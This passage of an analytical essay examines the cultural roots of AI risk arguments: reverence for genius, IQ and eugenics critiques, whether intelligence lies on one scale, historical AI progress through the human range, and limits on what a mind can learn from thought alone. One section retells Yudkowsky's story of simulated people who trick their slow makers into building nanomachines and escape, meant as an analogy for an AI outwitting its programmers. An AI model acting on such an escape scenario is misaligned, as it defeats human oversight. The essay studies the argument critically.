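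Ten days later Michael Vassar, a future president of the Singularity Institute, tried to measure how much test scores matter. In *Einstein's SATs and early recognition*, Vassar (2005) compared two Californian colleges, Harvey Mudd and Caltech, whose new students in 1995 had the same average SAT score, 1470. He said Harvey Mudd selected students almost entirely on the SAT, while Caltech didn't consider it at all. Given the colleges' sizes and ages, he expected Harvey Mudd's alumni to have about a sixth as many Nobel Prizes as Caltech's. He counted one for Harvey Mudd and eighteen for Caltech, and concluded that Harvey Mudd was roughly the practical limit of selecting people for IQ.

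Vassar's list only weakly supports his conclusion. More than half of the Caltech laureates on it took only graduate degrees there, whereas Harvey Mudd mainly teaches undergraduates. Only two of the laureates took bachelor's degrees at Caltech after Harvey Mudd opened in 1957. With so few cases, the comparison provides almost no evidence about IQ.

Vassar observed that by college age, none of the great figures under discussion, who included Newton, Leibniz and Einstein, had accomplishments that would be unusual among "Cal Tech students or SL4 posters". The comparison makes the young Newton seem less exceptional and suggests that Vassar had a high opinion of the mailing list's members.

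John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped found game theory and modern computing, was another benchmark. Vinge's 1993 essay quotes a colleague's memory of von Neumann talking about an approaching "singularity" in human history. Ozy Brennan's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* explains transhumanism to outsiders partly as the hope of giving people maths skills that rival von Neumann's. But none of Yudkowsky's three essays mentions von Neumann, and they are much better evidence that Yudkowsky admired Einstein, Jaynes and Conway.

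Later surveys of LessWrong readers asked for their IQ. In 2014, those who answered reported an average of 138, a score about one person in 200 reaches. Many respondents skipped the question, and people with high scores are probably more willing to report them. Some may have reported scores from childhood tests or unreliable online ones. Users of Clearer Thinking, a website that runs psychological studies, reported an average of 130 in a survey that included paid online workers, so self-reported scores seem to be too high outside LessWrong as well. The readers were probably much cleverer than average, but the exact figure means little.

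A high IQ is also an imperfect sign of genius. In *Also against individual IQ worries*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson cites the physicist Richard Feynman, whose reported score was unremarkable for a Nobel laureate. Aaronson explains that IQ enthusiasts care mainly about *g*, a statistical factor that correlates with nearly every measurable mental ability. An IQ test is only one way to estimate *g*, and not necessarily the best for every purpose.

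### Academic fields that prize brilliance

The founding communities may have picked up some of their admiration for brilliance from the academic fields they drew on. In 2015, Sarah-Jane Leslie, Andrei Cimpian and two colleagues published a survey of more than 1,800 academics in 30 disciplines at American universities. They asked respondents how far they agreed with statements about what success in their field requires, including one that top scholars need a special aptitude that can't be taught. The researchers compared each discipline's average answer with the proportion of women among its new PhDs.

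Disciplines with more emphasis on innate brilliance had fewer women and fewer African Americans. The pattern for women also held outside the sciences, and philosophy was among the fields with the most emphasis on brilliance. The researchers found that beliefs about brilliance predicted the proportion of women better than the other explanations they tested, including long working hours and the selectivity of graduate programmes. Donna Ginther and Shulamit Kahn disputed this, finding that beliefs about brilliance no longer predicted the proportion of women once they added measures of how mathematical each field is.

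Cave takes the study to show that a community which believes it values only brilliance becomes prone to bias about who has it. That is a stronger claim than a correlation between fields can support. Cave also cites more direct evidence of bias, a 2010 study in which managers in organisations that emphasised merit favoured men over women who performed equally well.

Mathematics, physics, philosophy and computer science all scored fairly high on belief in brilliance, and AI safety later recruited many of its members from these fields. An Oxford philosopher or a Californian programmer could therefore have formed a high opinion of exceptional minds through their own field, without any contact with extropians. If people absorb this belief from the culture around them, many of the founding communities' academic critics may hold it too.

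### The charge of descent from eugenics

Some critics trace this outlook to eugenics, a word Galton coined for the programme of improving a population by encouraging some people to have children and discouraging others. According to Cave's history, the word "intelligence" came into wide use as part of this movement and of arguments for white supremacy. Terman predicted that his tests would reveal "enormously significant racial differences". Carl Brigham, a psychologist who worked on the testing of 1.75 million American army recruits in the First World War, ranked races by intelligence in a 1923 book. He went on to create the SAT, and later admitted that his analysis of inherited racial differences was baseless.

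Cave uses this history to explain why people fear superintelligence. Aristotle argued that people who lack reason are slaves by nature, and European colonists claimed that their superior minds entitled them to rule. People who grow up with these ideas may expect a more intelligent machine to enslave them. Those whose privileges rest on a claim to intelligence have the most to lose, and Cave thinks this helps explain why affluent white men were the most vocal in the debate.

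Cave offers this as a hypothesis, and he has not measured whether people who believe in a hierarchy of intelligence fear machines more than others do. Aristotle said that the more intelligent *should* rule, whereas Bostrom said that a superintelligence might be *able* to take control, whether or not anyone thought it had the right to. Someone who believes Aristotle's claim may find Bostrom's easier to believe, but Bostrom's could be true even if Aristotle's is false. Cave takes no position on the science of general intelligence and does not suggest abandoning the term.

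Gebru and Torres made a broader charge in 2024 against what they call TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. These seven movements cover most of the founding communities. Anuja Jaiswal's summary, *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), traces their history through two waves of eugenics. The first, beginning with Galton, tried to control who had children. The second emerged in the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to make it possible to improve people within a single generation. Gebru and Torres hold that twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism and that all seven movements are closely connected to it. They trace the movements' "obsession with IQ" to the first wave and argue that its discriminatory attitudes persist. They also blame these ideologies for the race to build AGI and claim that talk of existential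 risk helps companies avoid accountability for present harms.

Globaia's digest of the paper includes Julian Huxley, the biologist and eugenicist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, and Bostrom's discussion of "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intelligent people will have more children. In January 2023 Bostrom apologised for an email he had sent to the extropians' list in the 1990s, in which he claimed that Black people are less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. He called the email disgusting and said it did not represent his views then or now. When Yudkowsky wrote in *Competent Elites* that nobody could talk about such truths in public, the first commenter answered that Charles Murray had done so in *The Bell Curve*, a 1994 book on intelligence and class that many critics regard as scientific racism.

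Brennan replies that Torres treats separate beliefs as a single ideology. An effective altruist can worry about AI without accepting transhumanism, and Torres groups Yudkowsky with the investor Marc Andreessen even though they want opposite policies. Brennan does grant that the label helps identify premises that such opponents share. In Brennan's view, the main disagreement is factual, because whether people worry more about AI or climate change depends on whether they expect AI to cause human extinction within thirty years.

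The blog post *Against TESCREALISM* answers the point about ancestry by tracing effective altruism to the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord instead of to eugenicists. It also complains that arguing from ancestry could discredit anything. That is a reasonable defence of effective altruism, but it does little for the extropians, who openly called themselves transhumanists. Yudkowsky shared their interest in enhancement, and his *Algernon's Law* (1996) offered a guide to raising human intelligence by brain surgery. He warned that any simple, major enhancement must bring an evolutionary disadvantage, presumably because natural selection would otherwise have made the change already.

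Some of what the founders wrote doesn't fit the charge well. Vassar called Shockley a racist for his later campaigning, and took his career as a reminder that intelligence is different from rationality. In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, another essay from 2008, Yudkowsky called intelligence the most unfair of the cards that life deals. As a teenager, he concluded that "the strong exist to serve the weak", and that they should do so by making everyone else equally strong. He shared Terman's belief in large inborn differences but drew nearly the opposite conclusion about what society should do.

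Critics have shown that the founding communities inherited some of their ideas and vocabulary from people who believed in eugenics, and that people in these communities made racist claims about intelligence. To cast doubt on the AI risk argument itself, critics would also need to identify a step that the people who developed it accepted only because of this inheritance. Neither Cave nor Jaiswal's summary of Gebru and Torres identifies such a step.

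### From admiration to alarm

Yudkowsky's history gives more direct evidence of influence. As a child, he decided that anyone who played down intelligence did not understand it. He came across the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1996, after picking a book by Vinge off a library shelf. It seemed to him "massively obvious in retrospect" that smarter-than-human minds would change the future more than any material technology, and he decided at once to spend his life creating them.

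His admiration at first made him less worried about AI. When someone asked how he knew that a superintelligence would be moral, he took the question as one more attempt to belittle intelligence. He had used his intelligence to work out his own ethics, so he assumed that a superintelligence would be supremely ethical. He could believe in the danger only after he gave up the idea that intelligence and goodness were linked, which was part of what he admired.

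He continued to link intelligence with power, writing in 2008 that his view of intelligence as "the lever that lifts worlds" had not changed. This is good evidence that at least one founder thought highly of intelligence before he argued that AI was a risk, and that he used this view as a premise. The evidence for Bostrom, Hanson and the others is weaker. Bostrom's search for "brainpower" when hiring, for instance, shows what he valued in colleagues but doesn't explain why he expected superintelligence to be powerful.

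Yudkowsky also wrote that his admiration for intelligence once led him to overestimate its power. For a time he was sure that the speed of light would be no barrier to a superintelligence. He had no evidence from physics for this and later blamed a "happy death spiral", his term for enthusiasm that makes people accept ever more flattering claims about the thing they admire. He came to see intelligence as part of the physical world and subject to its laws, and he dropped the claim.

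This correction makes a debunking argument harder to complete. The same enthusiasm produced Yudkowsky's belief about light and strengthened his belief in the lever, and it would have done so whether or not either was true. But when he learned to think of minds as physical systems, he gave up the first belief and kept the second. He may have kept it because he found independent reasons for it, or because no established law of physics contradicted it as plainly. His memoir fits both explanations.

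## Whether intelligence can be ranked on one scale

When Yudkowsky lectured on the intelligence explosion, he often drew a line to represent the scale of intelligence. He described two versions of it in his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*. The everyday version runs from the "village idiot" to Einstein. The version he preferred starts with a mouse, followed by a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein, all crowded near the left end, and continues far to the right.

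Yudkowsky based the spacing on how much brains differ in design. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and he thought they differed by at most some minor genetic "engine tweaks". A chimpanzee's brain differs much more from both. But chimpanzees also have those three structures, so sharing them doesn't justify the spacing. The argument must be that the structures differ more in size and wiring between species than between people. That is plausible, because all people belong to one species, whose ancestors split from the chimpanzee's millions of years ago.

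### Hofstadter's objection

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist and one of Yudkowsky's childhood heroes, saw the diagram at the 2006 Singularity Summit. He told Yudkowsky that it seemed wrong and that Einstein "should be way off on the right". Yudkowsky was speechless. He had learned about Jupiter brains, imaginary computers the size of a planet, when he was twelve, and he thought they belonged on the right of the scale. He called the disagreement a "cultural gap".

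Yudkowsky's other examples of minds on the right of the scale also came from science fiction, including Deep Thought, the computer in Douglas Adams's novels that deduces the existence of income tax before anyone has connected its data banks. He admitted that using such examples was "the logical fallacy of generalization from fictional evidence", but still thought science fiction helps people imagine minds beyond the human range.

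This is an unusually clear example of a cultural prior, because Yudkowsky himself traced his picture to fiction he had read as a child. But the fiction only affects how far the line extends to the right. He placed Einstein beside the village idiot because of an argument about their brains, and the merits of that argument don't depend on what he had read. Hofstadter, whose father won a Nobel Prize in physics, may also have had a cultural prior.

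Reverence for genius supports Hofstadter's placement, since someone in awe of Einstein will naturally put him far from everyone else. Yudkowsky's placement, the more alarming of the two, depends on his view that genius is less exceptional than people assume.

### What the spacing predicts about speed

In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), Scott Alexander explained why the distance between an average person and Einstein on a scale of intelligence matters for AI forecasts. Suppose AI reaches the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030. If Einstein is far above the average person, AI might match the average person in 2040 and Einstein in 2050. If Einstein is only just above the average person, AI could match the average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein on 2 January. People would have ten years to study machines of ordinary ability in the first case and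 one day in the second. *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (Grace, 2015) had already summarised and criticised the second kind of forecast, in which AI "will be superhuman before you notice it's nearly human."

Few experts expected machines to go abruptly from human-level to far superhuman ability. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), a reposted report on an older survey, gives experts' estimates of how soon machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions, once human-level machines existed. The median estimates were a 10% chance within two years and a 75% chance within thirty.

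The one-day forecast also assumes that a small difference in design takes little engineering work and makes little difference to performance. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*, a page by a group that studies the history of AI progress, argues that a small difference in design can take a lot of work and have a large effect on performance. Runners' bodies have nearly identical designs, yet the fastest people run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre runners. Harmful mutations also appear in every generation, so people would vary in ability however hard it was to improve on the best brains. Similarly, anyone can make a machine worse by breaking a random part, even if the machine was hard to design.

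The LessWrong post *How wide is human level intelligence* estimates that one standard deviation in human ability is like having 76% more neurons. The most exceptional of ten billion people would be about 6.5 standard deviations above the median, which is like having roughly six times as many neurons (1 + 0.76 × 6.5). In a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, a sixfold increase in size requires about 36 times as much computing power in training. The post says that brains probably don't scale this way. But if they did, a developer who doubled the computing power every six months would take more than two and a half years to cross a gap that looks tiny on the diagram.

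### Correlation, order and distance

The diagram relies on the strongest of three claims:

1. Human test scores correlate. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.
2. We can put all minds in order. Of any two minds, human, animal or machine, either one is more intelligent or they are equal.
3. Distances in that order mean something. It makes sense to say that the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee is larger than the gap between the village idiot and Einstein.

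Psychologists have strong evidence that people's scores on different tests correlate, and the factor *g* summarises this correlation. But people share a brain design, so whatever helps one ability may well help the others, whereas a chess program can improve enormously without learning a word. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that solving IQ-style puzzles correlates with wider ability "in one species" at best.

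Even a perfect ranking of minds would not show how far apart they are. The Mohs scale, for example, ranks minerals by which can scratch which. Topaz has a hardness of 8, corundum 9 and diamond 10, but by other measures the step from corundum to diamond is much larger than the step from topaz to corundum.

Alexander ran into this problem when he looked for an objective scale of animal intelligence. The closest thing he found was the encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with its body size. Mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. The gap between chimpanzees and humans is larger than the gap between mice and chimpanzees if we subtract the scores (5 points against 2), but smaller if we divide them (a factor of 3 against 5). Alexander did not know which method to use.

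Elo ratings measure skill at chess, but nobody has a comparable measure for minds in general. The difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, uses this to convert a chess system's lead over the strongest human player in history into an expected win rate of 98.8%.

Whether intelligence can be ranked on one scale matters for the intelligence explosion because Bostrom's equation gives the rate of change of intelligence, so it needs intelligence to be a quantity. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make the same point about graphs of exponential growth, which need something definite on the vertical axis. A defender of the equation could replace intelligence with something narrower, such as how quickly a system finds improvements to AI software. The claim would then be measurable, but it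 would be about only one ability.

### Kelly's objection and the nonlinear model

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *WIRED*, argued against the idea of a single scale in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017). He compared it to the old belief in a ladder of nature with humans on the top rung. If intelligence were a single dimension, he argued, we should be able to rank animals as different as a parrot, an octopus, a squirrel and a gorilla, but we have no measurement that does this. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is dim in other ways. Kelly concluded that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

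The animals are good evidence against a complete ranking of minds, but Kelly's conclusion is too strong. If one laptop has a faster processor, more memory and a longer battery life than another, it is the better laptop, even if we can't rank two laptops when each is better in some respect. Some comparisons between minds could be just as clear.

Kelly also predicted that "no one entity will do all we do better". Engineers have to make trade-offs, and after two centuries of industry no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. This is a better objection because it concerns what people can build. But trade-offs are most severe when resources are fixed, and developers can add hardware or connect many specialised programs into one system. Kelly also asked why humans couldn't already be at the maximum. They aren't in chess, at least, where the best program had a rating of 3558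 in July 2020, compared with a human record of 2882.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a more careful case against a single scale. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and it is more general the wider the range of goals and environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and no correct way to list them or decide how much each should count. A system might score 3.56 for intelligence under one model but would score very differently under another that is about as plausible.

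They call AI a "strange intelligence" because it combines abilities and failings in ways that people don't. This undermines some common arguments made by both sceptics and enthusiasts. One absurd mistake, such as confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle, doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence, any more than optical illusions show that people lack it. Nor is a high score on an IQ test evidence of broad ability.

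### Two systems that swap places

A small example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the weights. Three systems each have a score out of 100 for five abilities:

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 90 | 60 | 95 |
| Programming | 90 | 60 | 95 |
| Understanding images | 40 | 70 | 80 |
| Handling objects | 20 | 80 | 90 |
| Long-term planning | 60 | 80 | 90 |
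| **Average with equal weights** | 60 | 70 | 90 |
| **Average if mathematics and programming count for 35% each and the rest for 10% each** | 75 | 65 | 92.5 |

With equal weights, B is ahead of A by ten points. If mathematics and programming count for more, A is ahead by ten points. A software company might choose the second set of weights and a removal firm would not, and neither would be wrong about A or B.

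C beats both rivals at all five abilities, so it comes first under any weights. The best reply to Kelly and to Chilson and Schwitzgebel is that a rough order is enough if a system beats people at everything that matters. Bostrom's superintelligence has to beat people in almost every domain, and Good's machine has to beat them at all intellectual activities, so neither definition needs a single scale.

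But even with this reply, the distances still depend on the weights. C leads A by 30 points with equal weights and by 17.5 with the others. The reply also doesn't cover machines that beat people at some things and lose at others, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to remain like that as long as its architecture differs from ours.

In Good's argument, only one ability, designing machines, starts the explosion. The machine does not need to be better at everything, so a system like A might be enough.

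### How long AI took to cross the human range

Yudkowsky's spacing can also be compared with the historical record. Chess programs took about 49 years to cross the human range, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). A program from 1957 seems to have had an Elo rating of about 800, a beginner's level, although the evidence for that figure is poor. In 2006, the program Rybka reached 2902, above the best human rating. The 1957 program was probably also the first complete chess program, so machines spent almost no time below the human range compared with the decades they spent within it.

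AI also took decades to cross the human range in other board games. *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (AI Impacts, 2020) gives about 38 years, ending in 1994. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) gives more than 30 years, ending in 2017. Alexander had once used Go as evidence for Yudkowsky's view, but he was citing only the last part of this crossing, when programs went from never having won a fair game against a professional to beating the champion Lee Sedol within about six months.

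These games are an imperfect test of the diagram. A beginner can gain hundreds of rating points by practising, so the gap between beginner and champion reflects training as well as talent. Mice can't play chess, so we can learn little from chess about the gap between mice and people. Alexander suggested that human brains might be so badly suited to chess that the worst players are close to the worst possible. But he thought our brains are well suited to driving, and in 2017 self-driving cars also seemed to him to be stuck between the worst and best human drivers. He came to suspect that the human range might really be very wide.

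AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports much faster progress in image recognition, where programs went from untrained to trained human level in three years, from 2012 to 2015. The task was to name the object in a photograph, with five guesses allowed. The untrained level was the median score of five people, 81% correct, and the trained level was the score of one practised annotator, 94.9% correct. Few people have ever tried to become good at this task, which may be the only reason the human range is narrow.

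Language models have also improved quickly. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, report that leading systems passed human expert baselines in competition mathematics between 2023 and 2026, and that the length of the tasks they could complete with a 50% success rate doubled roughly every seven months. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 would have placed among the best human competitors in programming contests, according to the company's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), though the very best of them still solved more problems.

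How fast such progress looks depends partly on the units. *CodeElo* (2025) lists the ratings of human contestants on Codeforces, a website for programming contests. Only 35 points separate the 1st percentile from the 10th, but 75 points separate the 90th from the 93rd. A program that gained points at a steady rate would therefore pass the weak contestants quickly and then seem to slow down among the strong ones.

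In each of these cases, AI took more than a day to cross the range of human ability. Yudkowsky has since conceded that he underestimated the distance between the village idiot and Einstein, partly out of "youthful idealism". He added that it was less than 7% of AI's 75-year journey, or about five years. That is far shorter than the crossing took in chess, but long enough for millions of people to use AI systems with abilities between those two levels.

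The evidence doesn't refute two parts of his picture. First, slow progress through the human range doesn't show that there is little above it, and chess programs kept improving long after they had passed every human player. Second, a machine that improves itself might cross the range much faster. People did most of the work of improving chess programs, and AI Impacts cautions that past crossings are weaker evidence about a self-improving machine.

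### Uneven abilities in 2025 and 2026

Recent systems look more like A than C. Margondai and colleagues found in July 2026 that AI had exceeded expert baselines in graduate-level science questions, software engineering and structured medical diagnosis. They thought people still had a decisive advantage in working reliably over long tasks, knowing how far to trust their own answers, learning from few examples and solving novel problems. The last advantage already looks doubtful, since AI systems solved several famous open problems in mathematics later that year. ScienceBlog reports that robots succeed at only about 12% of real household tasks, such as folding laundry.

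Training methods explain some of this unevenness. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up around the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, but mainly in programming and mathematics. Developers can reward a model for millions of correct attempts in these subjects because a computer can check the answers, which it can't do for a business strategy or a friendship.

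Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, ranks language models by a single number. On its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 158.55 in March 2026. The index resembles an IQ score and works for much the same reason, since both compare minds of similar design on similar tests. But the uncertainty ranges of neighbouring models often overlap, and the index can't be used to compare a language model with a squirrel.

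For a threat model, a system's overall intelligence score matters less than which abilities it has. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* describes hypothetical minds with separate scores for social, spatial and scientific intelligence. Combinations of these scores differ in how hard they are to build and how much power they give, and the easiest to build need not be the most powerful. A system that could break into computers better than any person would be just as dangerous if it couldn't fold laundry. If the harm in question required keeping to a plan for several months, a system that couldn't do so might be safer.

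## How much a mind can discover by thought alone

Yudkowsky made his most vivid case for the power of thought in *That Alien Message*, a 2008 story on Overcoming Bias. The story is set in a world where the average IQ is 140 by our standards and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One day the stars begin to flicker, one each second, in a pattern that encodes a message. The flickering stops after a month and a half, when about 4.2 million bits have arrived. The message is a kind of picture, and another one arrives ten years later.

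Physicists compare the two pictures and infer that they show objects moving in five-dimensional space. The third picture shows how the objects accelerate, and the physicists have to make major revisions to their theory, but the fifth looks almost exactly as they expected. Over a very long time, people work out that they live in a simulation and that its alien makers are slow and not very bright. They trick the aliens into building nanomachines for them, which takes only three days for the aliens. Yudkowsky wanted readers to imagine themselves as the AI and the aliens as its programmers.

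He concluded that even Einstein came nowhere near making efficient use of the data from his senses. He claimed that a "Bayesian superintelligence, hooked up to a webcam" would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory that mass curves space and time, after seeing three video frames of a falling apple, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. One frame might even be enough if it showed how a blade of grass bends.

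The people in the story have several advantages over a machine with a webcam, including a universe of their own to study, a long mathematical tradition, and ten years to think about each picture. Before they escape, they also read the aliens' physics papers and learn more from the aliens' experiments than the aliens did, so even they need experimental results as well as thought.

### The ideal reasoner

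Yudkowsky compared Einstein with Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal of learning from data that bears the name of the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. The ideal reasoner starts with every hypothesis that a computer program can express. It gives each program a starting weight that halves with every extra bit of length:

starting weight = 1 ÷ 2^(length of the program in bits)

Solomonoff induction applies Bayes' theorem, so programs that predict the data well gain weight and the others lose it. If one program is ten bits longer than another, it starts with about a thousandth of the shorter program's weight. To catch up, it must assign the data about a thousand times the probability that the shorter program does.

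No computer can do this, because there are infinitely many programs and no general way to tell which of them will ever produce an answer. Yudkowsky used this ideal reasoner as an upper limit, and he accepted that the available data limits what even it can learn. On average, one more bit of data eliminates at most half of the remaining possibilities, and a bit uncorrelated with a quantity carries no information about it.

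His 2007 essay *Einstein's Arrogance* works out how much evidence it takes to find a hypothesis in the first place. Picking one out of a hundred million takes about 27 bits, because 2²⁷ is about 134 million. A small webcam image (640 × 480 pixels at 24 bits each) contains more than seven million bits, but most of them describe things like the colour of the apple, and only those related to gravity can help the machine.

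### What a webcam can see of gravity

A typical webcam takes 30 frames a second. Three frames cover a fifteenth of a second, in which a dropped apple falls about two centimetres. Two frames are enough to estimate the apple's speed and three are enough to estimate its acceleration, which is presumably why Yudkowsky chose three.

Suppose, more generously, that the camera watches the apple fall a whole metre. At the Earth's surface, general relativity's corrections to Newton's theory have roughly this relative size:

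g × R ÷ c² ≈ 9.8 × 6,400,000 ÷ 300,000,000² ≈ 7 parts in 10 billion

Here g is the acceleration of a falling object, R is the Earth's radius in metres and c is the speed of light. Over one metre, the correction is about 0.7 nanometres, the width of a few atoms. If the image covers a metre with a thousand pixels, each pixel covers a millimetre, which is over a million times the correction.

Newton's own theory makes two further predictions about the fall. Gravity gets slightly stronger as the apple approaches the Earth, and a second apple falling half a metre away pulls on the first. The webcam can't detect these effects either:

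| Effect over a one-metre fall | Change in the apple's position | Share of one pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity gets stronger nearer the Earth | about 50 nanometres | 1 in 20,000 |
| General relativity's correction | about 0.7 nanometres | 1 in 1.4 million |
| Pull of a second apple of 100 grams | about 0.003 nanometres | 1 in 370 million |

Newton's theory, Einstein's theory and a constant downward force therefore all predict the same images. The likelihood ratio between them is almost exactly one, so their relative odds are almost the same after the third frame as before the first. If the machine gives general relativity substantial weight at that point, that weight must come from its starting weights, not from the frames.

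This makes the claim trivially true of the ideal reasoner, which considers every hypothesis before it sees anything. A machine that someone could build would have time to consider only a tiny fraction of them. A fair standard for such a machine comes from *Einstein's Arrogance*, where Yudkowsky argued that Einstein must already have had enough evidence to single out his equations when he first thought of them. The machine would need that much evidence too, and three frames of an apple don't provide it.

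### titotal's objections and the replies

A computational physicist who writes as titotal analyzed Yudkowsky's claim in 2023. He took it to mean that the machine would give general relativity a decent probability, not just write down the equations, which a monkey with a typewriter could also do. He granted that a superintelligence might learn a lot from its first few images. If the apple turned slightly between two frames, for example, the machine might infer that it was a solid, three-dimensional object. But he argued that each further frame would add less, and that the 21st would add little to the first 20.

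titotal also pointed out that two apples falling side by side don't visibly move towards each other, which looks like evidence against Newton's claim that masses attract. If they floated half a metre apart in empty space, each would move about a nanometre in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is ten times smaller because of a slip in his arithmetic, but this doesn't affect his conclusion.) A gentle breeze pushes an apple billions of times harder than the other apple pulls it. To measure such a weak force, the physicist Henry Cavendish needed lead balls of about 160 kilograms, a very sensitive balance, and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

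The machine would also have simpler explanations for the fall, such as that the ground might exert a constant force on everything or that the camera might be on an accelerating spaceship. To explain the fall by Newton's theory, the machine would have to suppose an unseen object some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple. titotal then revealed that the apple and grass pictures in his post were computer-generated, and that the software that made them contained neither theory of gravity.

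The spaceship example partly supports Yudkowsky, because Einstein's theory grew out of the idea that someone in a closed room can't tell gravity from acceleration. A machine that thought of the spaceship would have found one of Einstein's starting points, but it would still be a long way from the idea that mass curves space and time, since none of the frames show a mass doing so.

The best reply to titotal was that he had treated Newton's theory as the default without justifying it. Einstein's equations might be just as simple as Newton's to a mind as familiar with curved spaces as we are with flat ones. titotal answered that Einstein's equations seemed natural to him because he already knew special relativity and Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism, which the machine would not know. This is a good answer, although nobody has worked out which theory can be written as the shorter computer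 program.

Other readers looked for more information in the images. Drops of water on the apple bend light, so the machine might discover the laws of light first and reach relativity from there, roughly as physicists did. But a webcam records only three broad bands of colour, so it is a poor instrument for studying light. One reader argued that the known laws of physics might fit into less than a kilobyte, much less than an image takes up. Another replied that a program also has to specify a planet, a camera and an apple to reproduce the image. That description would probably be much longer than the laws, so the ideal reasoner might prefer a more complicated law if it led to the image more directly.

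*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a post by a pseudonymous computer scientist, adds that a machine may be unable to extract an answer even when the data contains it. A map contains all the information needed to find the shortest route through two hundred cities, but a computer that tried every route would not finish within the lifetime of the universe. Mathematicians do find exact solutions to problems of this size, by ruling out most routes without trying them. The post allows for such shortcuts but argues that a machine can skip steps only by using knowledge it already has, which it must have got from somewhere. The same applies to a machine whose starting weights happen to favour general relativity.

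These objections refute the claim about the apple. But as titotal acknowledged, a real AI would have far more than three frames. Yudkowsky's more modest claim, that people learn much less from their data than a better thinker could, may still be right.

### How Einstein found general relativity

Yudkowsky's main evidence for the modest claim was Einstein. In *Einstein's Speed*, published just before the story, he described general relativity as a triumph of armchair reasoning. Einstein began with principles, such as the one about the closed room, spent several years learning the mathematics of curved spaces, and wrote down the simplest theory with the properties he wanted. Astronomers knew of a small drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory couldn't explain, but as far as Yudkowsky knew, Einstein used it only at the end, to check his answer. Yudkowsky also wrote that Einstein never needed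 further experimental evidence to correct a mistake along the way.

Einstein checked his ideas about gravity against observations while he was still developing them. He was interested in Mercury from early in his search for a new theory, according to *The Einstein-Besso Manuscript on the Motion of the Perihelion of Mercury*, an editorial note in his collected papers. *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury* (Janssen and Renn, 2021) describes how he and his friend Michele Besso tested a draft theory on the planet in June 1913. The draft accounted for only 18 of the roughly 43 arcseconds per century of unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Einstein kept quiet about this result and kept working on the theory for about two more years. After he gave it up, he listed the result among his reasons.

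The two men's first answer had been about 1,800 arcseconds, because they had used a value for the Sun's mass that was ten times too large. Einstein wrote "independently checked" beside it. He almost certainly realised it was wrong, since it was more than three times the effect of all the other planets combined, but Janssen and Renn think Besso found the mistake first.

Norton (2000), in *Nature is the Realisation of the Simplest Conceivable Mathematical Ideas*, gives evidence both for and against discovery by thought alone. While drafting general relativity, Einstein alternated between starting from physical requirements and looking for the most natural equations in the new mathematics. He wrongly concluded that the two strategies gave different results, chose the physical one, and spent over two years on a defective theory. In November 1915 he returned to the mathematical strategy and had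 the right equations by the end of the month. He later came to believe that "pure thought can grasp reality, as the ancients dreamed", but in the lecture where he said this, he also said that all knowledge of reality begins and ends with experience.

Einstein's success therefore shows that a good thinker can find a deep theory with very little new data, but not that he could have found it without the old data. Yudkowsky agreed, writing that Einstein was "still data-driven" because he had inferred the new law from the pattern of known laws. Generations of physicists had established those laws by experiment, and the machine with the webcam doesn't have them. Yudkowsky also warned that armchair reasoning has often failed, and that people remember the thinkers who reached the truth first on little evidence.

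Yudkowsky's mistake about Einstein is weak evidence about where his assumption came from. An Einstein who never needs correcting fits the popular idea of a genius better than the man in the Besso manuscript, which scholars had published in 1995. Admiration encourages this sort of error, but one error about Mercury doesn't show that admiration produced Yudkowsky's belief.

### Mathematics and theoretical physics in 2026

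Thought alone should go furthest in mathematics, because a proof needs no measurements and other people or a computer can check it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them because of a sign error. About 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

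On the same day, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain puzzles. Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. This makes it hard to argue that AI only recombines familiar techniques.

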